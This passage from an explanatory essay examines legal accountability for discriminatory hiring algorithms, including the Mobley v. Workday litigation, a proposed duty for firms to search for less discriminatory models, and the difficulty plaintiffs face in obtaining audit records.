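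The federal government has largely abandoned this kind of case. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. The EEOC's guidance on adverse impact in hiring software has been deleted. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion and the EEOC's proposal to rescind the federal guidelines put the four-fifths rule in doubt.

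None of these steps repealed Title VII, whose text provides for disparate-impact claims, and private plaintiffs can still sue. Private plaintiffs and civil rights groups brought most of the cases that shaped this area of law. A Supreme Court ruling could change their legal position.

### A duty to search for better models

Black, Koepke and colleagues propose requiring firms to search for less discriminatory alternatives before they use a model. Otherwise the plaintiff has to find the alternative, usually without the firm's data. The firm can easily train many equally accurate models and compare their disparities. Raghavan and Kim see some merit in pressing firms to search, since a firm may find a model with less adverse impact and little loss of accuracy.

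One objection is that no search is complete. In the earlier example, where the score gap varied by chance around 10 points with a standard deviation of 2, a company could expect a smallest gap of about 7 points after training 10 models, 5 after 100, and 3.5 after 1,000. Each further reduction takes ten times as many models. Hays and colleagues have proposed a statistical stopping rule that would let a company show a court that further training was unlikely to gain much.

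The apparent improvement may also be partly luck. If the test data are limited, each measured gap includes some error. Suppose this error also has a standard deviation of 2. The best of 100 models will then have a measured gap of about 3 points, but its true gap will average about 6.5. A firm should therefore measure the chosen model's gap again on data it did not use in the search.

Choosing a model because it selects more black applicants also raises a legal objection. The firm is considering race, and a white applicant who would have done better under another model might sue. Kim's answer, that nobody is entitled to a particular model, is more convincing here than it was for the sales firm, because when all the models are equally accurate and use the same inputs, none is the obvious standard of comparison. It is uncertain whether courts would accept this answer after the Supreme Court's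 2023 decision on college admissions.

The duty would also do little good if the firm searched only among models with the same faulty label. Thousands of models trained to predict hospital costs would probably all understate how ill black patients were. Changing the label can require records that the firm does not yet have.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known test of these laws is a lawsuit over hiring software. Derek Mobley is a black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He sued Workday, which supplied the software, instead of the employers.

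Workday argued that anti-discrimination law does not cover software vendors. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the case to continue in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal law counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and Lin held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers have delegated traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. She found that the complaint plausibly described software that takes part in decisions rather than simply applying the employer's criteria. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that the company finds workers for employers.

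The judge's reasoning bears on cases where a vendor controls the trainer and an employer only uses the screener. She asked Workday to imagine a vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject graduates of historically black colleges and sells it to employers who do not know this. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the law did not cover vendors, apparently nobody would be liable.

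Later rulings have mostly gone against Workday. In May 2025 the court let people over forty join a nationwide age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age-discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, as HR Dive reports, but Judge Lin did not. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

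In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under that law Workday is directly liable for its own conduct as an agent, whether or not its customers are liable. The ruling also let one plaintiff pursue the theory that hiring tools use signs of illness, such as medical leave, as proxies for disability.

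These rulings concern which claims may proceed, and the court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminates. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says that the three features at issue came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027.

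### Are algorithms easier to hold to account?

The 2019 claim that algorithms make discrimination easier to prove holds only if firms keep what went into the trainer and hand it over. Kleinberg and colleagues warned that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. They admitted that keeping records could be expensive, but noted that after the 2008 financial crisis Congress required firms to record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market.

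The *Mobley* plaintiffs have had much less access than this. The table shows what happened when they looked for the records an audit would need.

| Record | What an auditor could do with it | Result in *Mobley* |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' applicant data | Compare selection rates | Court refused to make Workday produce it |
| Applicants' ages | Test the age claim | Missing from the data the plaintiffs obtained, according to Workday |
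| Workday's bias tests | See what Workday knew about disparities | Protected by attorney-client privilege |
| Workday's reports on its own workforce | Look for disparities where Workday uses its own tools | Court ordered Workday to produce them |

Most of these results come from an order of 29 May 2026, which *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes in detail. The applicant data shows how records can exist without being available. Workday's contract says that customers own their data (CDF Labor Law, 2026), so the court found that Workday did not control it. But when the plaintiffs subpoenaed other companies for the data, some told them to get it from Workday.

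The bias tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. According to the law firm Houston Harbaugh, the privilege covers the test data, the code and the results. PYMNTS, summarising another firm's account, reports that Workday still had to produce the historical data underlying the tests, so the plaintiffs may be able to run some of their own. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing to keep it privileged. A company that follows this advice may learn more about its own screener but make it harder for outsiders to examine it.

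The plaintiffs' lawyers share some of the blame. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that they seemed not to have downloaded whole volumes of documents for months after Workday produced them. They also failed to file a further argument the judge requested about customer data and bias testing. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday said the plaintiffs' own expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

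The hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues is the best evidence for the 2019 claim, because access to the records let the researchers trace the disparity to the label. Doing the same with the memories of a few hundred doctors would be very hard. But the researchers did not have to win this access from an opponent in court. Together, the two cases suggest that Kleinberg and colleagues were right about what records can prove but too hopeful about who would get to see them.

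In *Mobley*, the vendor and its customers hold different records and each can refer the plaintiffs to the other, so storage rules alone would not solve the problem. A law could require vendors to keep the label, inputs and training sample, require employers to keep each applicant's score and group, and give courts a clear power to order both to produce these records. Lawyers' tests could then stay privileged, because the plaintiffs could run their own.
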